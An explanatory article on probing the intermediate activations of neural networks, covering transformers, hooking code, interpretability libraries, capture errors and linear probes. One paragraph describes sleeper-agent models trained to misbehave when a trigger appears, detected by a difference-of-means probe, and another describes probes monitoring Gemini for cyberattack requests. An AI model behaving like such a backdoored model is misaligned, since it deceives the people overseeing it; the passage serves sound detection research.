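# Probing the intermediate activations of neural networks: how it works, what it assumes and where it misleads

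## What probing a network's activations means

Probing is a way of finding out what a trained neural network has computed partway between its input and its output. A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list becomes the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text, and the lists in between are the network's activations. Nobody designs the activations. They depend on millions or billions of weights set by training, so a person who prints one out sees a long row of decimals with nothing to explain what they represent. To interpret them, a researcher records the activations at some layer and runs a small piece of analysis code on them, which returns a label, a score or a list of words. Most of the difficulty of probing is that this interpretation can look convincing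 and still be wrong.

### One sentence through a transformer

Much current work on probing concerns language models, most of which are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

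After the text "Not one hour but half", a natural next word is "an", as in "half an hour". If each word is a single token, the network has to score "an" above "a" before the noun that determines the article has appeared.

It begins by looking up a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each of the five tokens. At this point the vector for "hour" is the same as it would be in any other text. From here on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "half" can pick up something from "hour". The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the two updates, leaving aside a rescaling step called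 layer normalisation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h_new is the residual stream as it leaves. Layers only add to the stream, so the vector after layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus everything added by the attention and MLP parts of those twenty layers. These additions bring context into the vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

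After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "half" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final function converts the scores into probabilities, and a well-trained network should give "an" one of the highest.

In a language model, an activation belongs to one layer, one token position and one input. A 32-layer network produces 160 activations for a five-token input, even if we count only the residual stream as it leaves each layer.

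### The procedure and its two families

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations carry information about how "hour" sounds. The word starts with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, which is why we write "an hour"; "university" is the reverse. Probing for this information takes five steps.

1. Fix the network. Its weights stay as training left them, and nothing that happens later feeds back into them.
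2. Choose the inputs. Here they are sentences that contain both kinds of word, with a label for the first sound of each word.
3. Capture the activations. The researcher runs the network on every input and stores the vector at a chosen layer and token position, usually with a hook, a function that runs whenever that layer does.
4. Apply an analysis module, which takes a stored vector and returns a readout: "vowel", or 0.93, or ten words in order of score.
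5. Report the readouts, and where there are correct answers to check them against, how often they were right and how often a cruder method would have been.

A probe's score depends on more than the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) expresses the score as a function of the network, the classifier and the data each was trained on. A different classifier on the same layer can therefore give a different score, even when the network is unchanged.

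Most analysis modules are either probes or lenses. A probe is a small model that the researcher trains to predict one chosen property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and adds a constant; if the result is above zero, the probe predicts "vowel". Training sets the weights from the labelled examples, so the probe can predict only the property that the researcher chose to label.

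A lens maps an intermediate activation to scores over the model's own vocabulary, without needing labels. In the simplest case, it applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, skipping the remaining layers. At the position of "half", midway through the network, it returns a ranked list of tokens, which may or may not have "an" or "hour" near the top. Some lenses also involve fitting or averaging over many texts, but they are fitted to the network's own behaviour. A lens can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but only if a vocabulary token exists for it. No everyday token means "begins with a vowel sound", so a lens could easily miss that property, while a probe would find it at once.

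(There are also methods that have a language model describe an activation in whole sentences. Barez and colleagues report that these can go wrong by reconstructing the original input and then guessing an explanation from it.)

### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists decoded brain activity this way well before anyone probed language models. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to imaging studies such as Cox and Savoy's in 2003 and Kamitani and Tong's in 2005. Kamitani and Tong used a linear classifier to recover which orientation a person was looking at from scans of the visual cortex. This worked even though, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a typical point in such a scan covers roughly 40,000 neurons and has at most a slight bias towards one orientation.

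In machine learning, Belinkov finds the first classifiers of this kind in 2015, on fixed word vectors. The work that people usually cite for the linear version came a year later and dealt with images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers and called the classifiers probes. If h is the vector of features at some layer, the probe there computes

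softmax(W h + b)

which is a probability for each of the image classes that the network itself had learned to recognise. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio blocked any signal from flowing back into the network, and they compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Fitting such a classifier is also a convex problem, meaning that the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

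They first probed a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, placing a probe on each side of every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, the probe error fell at every step except for one small kink. But the error had already dropped from 8% to 2% through the layers before training, when the weights were still random. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training added anything to the activations.

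Alain and Bengio next probed ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They pooled each channel (one feature map, computed across the whole image) down to a single number, because the early layers of such networks have far too many features for a probe of reasonable size. They placed probes on the input and after each of the network's sixteen blocks, and measured the share of held-out images that each probe misclassified.

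| Where the probes sat | Channels | Probe error, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The classes almost always become easier to separate with a linear boundary in deeper layers. Some of this must come from the pooling, which gave the probe on the raw image three numbers and the last probe 2,048, since a linear classifier can separate classes more easily when it has more numbers. But the error also falls steadily within each group of blocks, where the count stays the same, including a large drop from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks 8 to 13. Probes on a third network, Inception v3, improved just as smoothly with depth when each received 1,000 randomly chosen features. That comparison is also only roughly equal, since 1,000 features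 might be a quarter of one layer and a fraction of a percent of another.

The pattern is interesting because training pushes only the last layer to separate the classes linearly, and the order in the middle layers is a by-product.

Alain and Bengio also showed a practical use for probes. They built a 128-layer network, deliberately too deep to train normally, and got it to train by adding a shortcut around the first half. Probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal, which the falling training error did not reveal.

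In the ResNet result, probes do better with depth because the information about the image takes a more usable form. The amount of information can't increase, because each stage computes its output from the stage before, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a step can never add information about the original image. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person would need the picture to recognize the danger in time to escape.

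### Three claims a readout may support

Information can be present in a network's activations without being easy to extract, and the network may not use it in either case. Belinkov notes that probing papers have often used words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them, which makes it easy to establish one claim and then assert another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same confusion across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Its distinctions between carrying information, having it in a usable format and actually using it fit probing well. The example of "hour" involves all three.

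The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations better than a stated baseline. This is easy to show for the sound of "hour". The vector that enters the first layer already identifies the word, so a large enough probe could memorise a pronouncing dictionary and look up the answer before the network has computed anything. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because the signal leaving the eye also contains, in some form, the identity of every object in view. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a probe of unlimited power can extract from an earlier layer anything it can extract from a later one, so its success is not evidence of what any particular layer does.

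A stronger claim is that the activations hold the property in a format that later layers could easily read. Suppose a linear probe groups "hour" with "apple" and "university" with "banana", and also correctly groups words absent from its training examples. A probe that had only memorised its training words would fail on the new ones. Then a direction in activation space correlates with the sound of a word, and any later component that can take a weighted sum could read it. But how easy a property is to read always depends on what is reading it. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key.

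In a transformer, there is a fairly good reason to let a linear probe stand in for the later layers, because the attention and MLP parts both start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, as a linear probe does. Ivanova and colleagues are more cautious, since most of what happens between one layer and the next is nonlinear, and a linear probe models that poorly. Both points seem right, so a linear probe's success is decent evidence that later layers could read the property, but its failure is much weaker evidence that they could not.

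The strongest claim is that the network uses the property. Even a perfect linear probe for vowel sounds doesn't establish this. The network may score "an" highly after "half" only because "half an hour" is a common phrase, while the information about sound in its activations has no effect. Testing for an effect requires altering the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the prediction changes from "an" to "a". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies this choice of article, first looking for a linear direction for the sound and then testing whether the prediction of the article depends on it.

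There is evidence that activations can contain decodable information that the system doesn't use. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, although those sounds accounted for a negligible part of the variation in the activations. This doesn't prove that the model ignores speech sounds, but it does show that a probe needs only a small trace of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that the category of an object a person sees can be decoded across broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that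 if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence of what the activity represents.

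## Attaching code to a layer and capturing activations

The software that runs a network normally discards each activation once the later layers have used it. To keep one, a researcher attaches a hook to the part of the network that produces it. Most open language models run in PyTorch, a Python library that represents every part of a network as an object called a module. The whole transformer is a module, each layer (or block) is a module inside it, and the attention and MLP parts are modules inside each layer. A researcher can attach a hook to any of them.

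This pseudocode, which is close to real Python, captures the residual stream as it leaves layer 12:

```
saved = []

def record(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0] if is_tuple(output) else output
    saved.append(hidden.detach().clone())

model.eval()
handle = model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(record)
try:
    with no_gradients():
        model(tokens)
finally:
    handle.remove()
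```

Registering the hook only adds `record` to a list that belongs to layer 12. When the model runs, layer 12 computes its output, and PyTorch calls `record` with the module, its inputs and its output before passing that output to layer 13. The output is a tensor, a block of numbers with one axis for the texts in the batch, one for token positions and one for the coordinates of each vector. For the single text "Not one hour but half", in a model of width 8,192, the shape is 1 × 5 × 8,192.

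The function then uses `detach` and `clone` to make a safe copy of the activations. PyTorch normally records how it computed each tensor, because training needs that history, and a stored tensor can keep the whole history in memory. `detach` returns a tensor without the history. The `no_gradients` line already stops PyTorch from recording it, so `detach` is a backup here. A detached tensor still shares memory with the original, so if a later step adds something to the residual stream in place, the saved values change too. `clone` prevents this by copying the values into new memory.

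Because `record` returns nothing, the real output continues to layer 13. If `record` returned a tensor, PyTorch would pass that on instead. The hook would stay on the model after the run, so the last line removes it, and `finally` makes sure this happens even if the run crashes.

A pre-hook works the same way but runs before the module and receives its input. This helps when the vector of interest isn't the output of any module. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) place a pre-hook on the last matrix of the layer 16 MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, which takes the MLP's hidden units as input. Their hook overwrites three of those units, which makes the model produce something like "lie" instead of "truth", but the same hook could record the units instead.

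### Which vector is "layer 12"?

The two update equations given earlier left out normalisation. With it, a layer in GPT-2 and many later models computes

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_new = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Layer normalisation (LN) works on one vector at a time. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Many newer models use a variant that does not subtract the mean.

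A researcher can record any of the quantities in these equations, as well as several inside Attn and MLP. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this work, gives each of them a named capture point. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small and come from TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

| Capture point | Older TransformerLens name | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention (h) | hook_resid_pre | 768 |
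| The same, normalised, before the learned scale and shift | ln1.hook_normalized | 768 |
| One attention head's output | attn.hook_z | 64 |
| Attention output, all 12 heads combined | hook_attn_out | 768 |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP (h′) | hook_resid_mid | 768 |
| MLP hidden units, before or after their nonlinearity | mlp.hook_pre, mlp.hook_post | 3,072 |
| MLP output | hook_mlp_out | 768 |
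| Residual stream after the block (h_new) | hook_resid_post | 768 |

Six of these rows have 768 numbers, so code that picks the wrong one will usually run without an error. But they contain different information. The MLP output contains only what this MLP added, while the residual stream after the block also contains everything from earlier layers. Normalisation (before the learned scale) gives all vectors nearly the same length, so a probe placed after it can't read information that the network encoded only in the length.

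"Layer 12" may also refer to different layers in different studies. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can return a list of hidden states without any hooks. Entry 0 is the embedding, so entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer, which is layer 11 in code that counts from zero. In many models, only the final entry has been through the last normalisation.

The library can change the vector as well. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading, by default. One adjustment, centring, makes every matrix that writes to the residual stream write a vector with mean zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the recorded residual stream doesn't. If a linear probe has weights w and the raw vector x has mean μ, the probe's weighted sum is w·x on the raw vector and

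w·x − μ(w₁ + w₂ + … )

on the centred one. Unless the probe's weights sum to zero, its score shifts by an amount that depends on the input. Version 3 of TransformerLens no longer adjusts the weights unless the user asks, so a probe trained on activations from version 2 may misread those from version 3, even on the same model with the same text.

Documentation doesn't always make clear what a capture point returns. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the current list of capture points, describes `attn.hook_out` both as the attention output, Attn(LN(h)), and as the residual stream after attention, h′. These differ by h. To find out which one the code returns in GPT-2, a researcher can add the stream entering a block, the supposed attention output and the MLP output. The sum should equal the stream leaving the block, up to rounding. If it is too large by about h, the supposed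 attention output was h′. Choices of layer and token, discussed in a later section, can be compared across studies only if each study names the exact capture point, the library version and any weight adjustments.

### Libraries and their designs

Plain hooks are enough for recording the residual stream in one model, but they become awkward across several because each architecture has its own names and conventions. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

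The format of a layer's output can also change between library versions. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, layers of Llama and Qwen models return a plain tensor instead of a tuple (a short list whose first item was the tensor). Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The expression `output[0]` used to give the activations for all texts, but on a plain tensor it gives only those for the first text. If the code then takes `[:, -1]`, which was meant to select the last token of every text, it gets the last coordinate at every token of the first text, without raising an error. The pseudocode above tests for a tuple for this reason.

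TransformerLens originally avoided the problem by rewriting each model inside a single common implementation, called HookedTransformer, with a hook point around every activation. Code written for one model then worked on the others, but the rewritten model might not exactly match the original. Dumas writes that such custom implementations introduce "numerical mismatch with the original models", but later in the paper says only that they "may introduce subtle differences", and doesn't measure the size of the mismatch.

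The closest thing to a measurement is in TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, where the library's developers report tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. At half precision, the errors in the output scores relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is small compared with most gaps between a model's top candidates, but a standard deviation can hide large individual errors. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different expert, after which the activations may differ greatly. The developers suggest skipping the weight adjustments or using higher precision.

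This complaint now applies mainly to old code. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (April 2026), Larson, the library's main maintainer, announced that it had stopped rewriting models. Its new TransformerBridge keeps the Hugging Face implementation and attaches uniform hook points to it through an adapter for each architecture. Larson concedes that any divergence in the rewritten models had been "a latent source of bugs". The new version supports 48 architectures and some 9,000 models, and a test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. The older HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the developers intend to remove it in the next major version.

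NNsight worked on the original models from the start. The user writes operations on activations inside a block of code, and the library carries them out when the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show their "truth" example in six lines of ordinary hook code and three lines of NNsight. In their design, the library turned the instructions into a graph that it could run locally or send to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. Model size was part of the motivation. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight still waits until the model runs to carry out the operations, and it can still run them remotely. It works with any PyTorch model, but users need to write operations in the order the model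 reaches them.

Dumas built nnterp as a thin wrapper around NNsight, so that `model.layers_output[5]` means the same thing for GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and others. When a model loads, nnterp tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1 (if the user has enabled them) and that changing an activation changes the model's output. According to Dumas, these tests caught the tuple change on the day it appeared. The nnterp documentation suggests that an untested architecture is probably working if it loads successfully. That seems a fair first guess, but a shape test can't distinguish two vectors of the same width, and Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness.

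The pyvene library is designed more for changing activations than for recording them. It stores each intervention as a dictionary that researchers can save and share, and it works on any PyTorch model. Penzai, from Google DeepMind, is for models written in the JAX framework. It represents a network as a tree of parts, and researchers capture an activation by inserting a part that saves whatever passes through it.

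TorchLens (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) is the most exhaustive tool, designed to record the result of every operation in a forward pass, including those between modules, where ordinary hooks can't attach. To test the saved values, it restarts the computation from each saved activation and checks that the network reaches the same output, then replaces the activation with random numbers and checks that the output comes out wrong. Without the second check, a value that had no effect on the output would pass even if it were incorrect. The developer withdrew release 3.0.0 as an accidental version jump and recommends 2.16.0 or 2.17. Version 2.17.0 came out on May 1, 2026, according to *torchlens* on the download tracker pepy.tech.

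The main drawback of working inside Hugging Face's code is its slowness. *vLLM Lens*, a tool that extracts activations from the faster vLLM engine, reports a speed difference of around ten times. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the tool's own developers, but a large gap could easily decide which library to use for a million prompts, though it hardly matters for a thousand.

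### How much to keep

Saving every layer's activations is convenient for a short text and impractical for a large dataset. Consider a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of width 8,192, about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, with each number stored in 2 bytes. One vector per layer comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.31 MB for each token.

A million tokens, which is only a few novels' worth of text, would take 1.31 TB. If the researcher instead keeps one layer, at the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, the total is

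10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 164 MB,

which fits easily on a laptop.

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) do the same calculation for a single generated text of 1,500 tokens and get 1.97 GB for the residual stream alone, or about 5.9 GB with the attention and MLP outputs included. Attention patterns take even more memory, because every head has a weight for each pair of positions. With 64 heads in each of the 80 layers, the patterns for one 1,500-token text would take about 23 GB.

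A first run on a small sample can save activations from a few layers, from which one or two are chosen for the full run. Stopping the model early also saves compute. Recording layer 12 doesn't require computing layers 13 to 79, and TransformerLens has an option to stop at a given layer. The hook should select the positions to keep and move their activations off the graphics card. Otherwise, memory fills with activations that will be discarded anyway.

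### Errors that produce no error message

Most mistakes in capturing activations still produce vectors of the right shape. A probe can often get a respectable score on these vectors, so the score is a poor way to detect the mistake.

Padding is a common source of errors. To run texts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the padding goes on the right, the last position holds a dummy token for every text except the longest. Padding on the left fixes this, but it can give the real tokens the wrong position numbers in models that number positions from the start of the row. One can check for these errors by running a few short texts alone and comparing the vectors with those from the batch, which should agree up to rounding.

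The model may also receive slightly different text from what the researcher intended. Many models are meant to receive a special token at the start, and according to TransformerLens' notebook, the small models its creator trained "will likely break" without one. Libraries differ in whether they add it. In the notebook, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" becomes ten tokens in GPT-2, one for each of the nine words and one start token. The current nnsight example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", also becomes ten tokens in GPT-2, but all ten are text because "Eiffel" takes three. The two libraries would therefore record different activations for the same sentence and weights.

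Chat models also need a template of special markers around each turn of the conversation. Text without the template is unlike anything from the model's chat training. If the template inserts a start token and the tokenizer adds another, the input will have two. A researcher can catch all of these problems by converting the final token numbers back to text, special tokens included, and reading a few examples. Printing the token at the captured position is also useful.

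Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Calling `model.eval()` turns it off, but turning off gradients does not, and people confuse the two. A model may still be in training mode just after fine-tuning. If two runs on the same input give vectors that differ by more than the last digit or so, something random is still active.

Reduced precision usually does less damage. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 covers a huge range but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, the numbers it can represent are 4 apart, so if one coordinate of the residual stream is that large, small additions to it disappear. The other common format, float16, has finer steps but overflows to infinity above 65,504. To check for these problems, a researcher can capture a small sample in 32 bits, compare its vectors and probe scores with the 16-bit ones, and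 search the saved data for infinities.

Sometimes a hook never runs or has nothing to record. Fast attention code merges several steps into one and never writes out the full table of attention probabilities, so reading them through nnterp requires a slower implementation. A fused MLP routine may use a module's weights directly without calling the module, so a hook on it never runs. TorchLens can't trace the operations in a compiled model, but it raises an error or a warning. A silent failure is most dangerous when `saved` still holds the previous batch, because the analysis then pairs old activations with new labels. Emptying `saved` before each run and counting the hook calls will expose this. One forward pass should call the hook once. With the usual caching, generating 20 new tokens calls it 20 times, first for the whole prompt and then for one position at a time.

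With large models, the width of the recorded vectors also needs checking, because the software splits the work across several graphics cards. Desai and colleagues note that hidden states can end up divided between devices, so a hook on one card may record only part of a vector, in which case the width will be too small.

The first token needs separate treatment even when the capture code works correctly. In many language models, the residual stream vector at the first position is far longer than at any other. A common explanation is that attention heads put their weight there when no other position holds relevant information. Averaging over all positions can then produce a vector that mostly describes the first token, and rescaling the data by its overall spread can shrink the differences between the rest. Printing the average vector length at each position reveals the problem, and the usual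 remedy is to drop the first position. If the start token is missing, the first real word takes its place, which would distort the vector for "Not" in "Not one hour but half".

Finally, a hook meant only to record activations can change the model's computation if it returns a value or edits the tensor in place. A line such as `output -= output.mean()`, written to tidy the data before saving it, also subtracts the mean from what the next layer receives. In the TransformerLens notebook, a deliberate in-place edit that zeroes part of one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small raises the model's loss on a sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. If a hook like that stays attached after a crash, every later capture comes from the altered model. A researcher can rule this out by comparing the model's output scores before attaching any hooks, with the recording hook attached, and after removing it.

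## Training a classifier on captured activations

The saved activations and their labels form a table with one row per input, one column per coordinate of the activation vector and a last column for the label. For a probe that predicts whether a word starts with a vowel sound, one row might contain the 4,096 numbers recorded at "hour" in some sentence, followed by a 1 for "vowel". Training the probe means finding a function of those 4,096 numbers that predicts the label, including for words outside the training data.

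### From labelled sentences to a test score

The input sentences can reveal the label the probe is meant to predict. In "an hour" and "a banana", the article shows whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, and attention can carry that information to the noun's position before the hook records anything there. Using "the hour" and "the banana" instead avoids this problem.

The researcher splits the data into training data to set the probe's weights, validation data to choose between versions of the probe, and test data for the final score. All the sentences containing a given word, such as "hour", should go into the same part. Otherwise the probe may score well on the test data just by matching words to their training labels.

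The next step is to standardise each coordinate:

x_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

Here h_j is the recorded value, and m_j and s_j are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training rows. Computing m_j and s_j over all the rows would leak some information about the test data into training.

A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has too many weights for 1,000 examples to determine. Barring accidental alignments, some weighted sum plus a constant will perfectly separate up to 4,097 points under any labels, including random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty such as λ‖w‖² to the quantity that training minimises, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of single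 examples. Standardising the coordinates also matters here, because otherwise a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, and so is penalised very little.

To choose λ, the researcher fits a probe for each of several values, keeps the one with the best validation score, and runs it once on the test data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. One task was to tell whether a headline had run on the front page. They tried ten settings for each type of probe, and their test sets had 1,945 examples on average and at least 100 each. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

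A probe in use needs a cut-off between "yes" and "no", which AUROC doesn't require. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each cut-off on validation data by minimising a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Real attacks are rare, so even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber true ones.

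### Four kinds of probe

In the formulas below, x is the standardised activation, y is the label (1 or 0), and m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the two classes in the training data.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first part, called cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes. For example, if the weighted sum plus the constant is 2, the probe gives "vowel" a probability of 0.88. The cross-entropy is then 0.13 if the label is "vowel" and 2.13 if it isn't.

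A difference-of-means probe takes the direction from one class mean to the other, and puts the boundary halfway between them:

w = m₁ − m₀, b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2

This method needs no iterative fitting and can work with very few examples. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used it on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, as Barez and colleagues describe. They built the direction from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one in which the assistant answers "yes" to whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". The resulting probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of activation were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on subtler properties.

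Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for the way coordinates vary within each class:

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier is more accurate than LDA with the right cut-off, and logistic regression approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows. S is hard to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates the estimate has no inverse. A common fix is to add a constant to each diagonal entry. As that constant grows, the direction of w approaches that of the difference between the class means.

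A probe with one hidden layer can also learn nonlinear patterns:

f(x) = v·ReLU(Ux + c) + b

U is a matrix with one row per hidden unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe with this hidden layer can learn a rule like "exactly one of these two features is present", which no single weighted sum can express. But with 100 hidden units it has 409,801 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe, so it can memorise far more (control tasks, discussed later, measure this). The result also depends on the random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median start, this lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003 across probe designs.

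### Why probe weights don't show where a property is stored

An example with two coordinates shows how two of these probes differ. Suppose the positive class has mean (1, 0) and the negative class has mean (−1, 0). Both classes are Gaussian and equally common. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

The second coordinate, x₂, has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe that reads only x₂ can't do better than guessing. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), so a probe that uses it as its direction ignores x₂ and classifies by the sign of x₁. In each class, the mean of x₁ lies one standard deviation from the boundary, so this probe is right 84.1% of the time.

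For LDA, the inverse of the covariance matrix is proportional to

[ 1, −0.9 ]
[ −0.9, 1 ]

Multiplying by (2, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.9), so the score is x₁ − 0.9x₂. Its class means are still 1 and −1, but its variance within each class is

1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The standard deviation is therefore 0.436, which puts each mean 2.29 standard deviations from the boundary, and the accuracy rises to 98.9%.

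The improvement comes from cancelling noise. Most of the random variation in x₁ also appears in x₂, so subtracting x₂ removes it. For example, an activation from the positive class at (−0.5, −1.4) has a negative x₁, so the difference of means misclassifies it. But its very low x₂ indicates that noise has pushed both coordinates down. The LDA score is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which is positive, so LDA classifies the activation correctly.

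So LDA gives x₂ a weight nearly as large as that of x₁, even though x₂ alone contains no information about the class. Conversely, if the class means were (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9), with the same covariance, x₂ alone would classify 81.6% of examples correctly, but LDA would give it a weight of zero because x₂ would add nothing to what x₁ provides.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a linear classifier can give a large weight to an input that carries no information about the class. In its two-channel example, the best linear classifier gives the channel with no class information twice the weight of the informative one. Researchers who trained classifiers on brain recordings often took large weights to mean that the corresponding parts of the brain were involved in a task. In an extreme case,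 a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe's weight vector is a filter. For a single linear probe, their formula for the corresponding pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

where Σₓ is the covariance of the data with both classes taken together. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example above, Σₓ has 2 in place of the first 1 on the diagonal because the classes differ along x₁. Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0), and dividing by the variance of the score, also 1.19, gives the pattern (1, 0). The spurious weight on x₂ is gone. Weights are proportional to patterns only when the coordinates are uncorrelated, which Haufe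 and colleagues say hardly ever holds in brain data. There is no reason to expect it in a residual stream either.

Neuroscientists still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, then compares only the absolute values of the entries, because their signs can depend on things like how the classes are labelled.

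In neural networks, the problem arises when someone ranks neurons by their probe weights to find which ones store a property. It also arises when a probe reads several layers at once, since a large weight on layer 5 may only be cancelling noise in layer 20. In the residual stream, single coordinates have no special status, so the question is usually which direction represents the property. The weights can mislead here too, since LDA gives (1, −0.9) although the class means differ only along (1, 0). Probe weights therefore don't show which neuron, layer or direction stores a property. The pattern better describes where the probe's signal appears, but it depends on the probe having found the right signal, and it doesn't show that the network uses that signal.

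A probe that cancels noise also depends on the noise staying correlated in the same way. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to zero on new data, LDA's accuracy would drop to 77.1%, while the difference of means would stay at 84.1%.

### From many tokens to one score

A text produces an activation at every token, but the label often belongs to the whole text. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activation. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the entire text. Using the last token is simple, but it works only if the network has carried the relevant information to that position.

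Kramár and colleagues needed to find an attack request anywhere in a prompt, so they used every token. They fit many existing probes into one framework with three steps: transform each token's activation, turn the result into one or more scores, and aggregate the scores over the text. The simplest version leaves the activations as they are and averages the token scores:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

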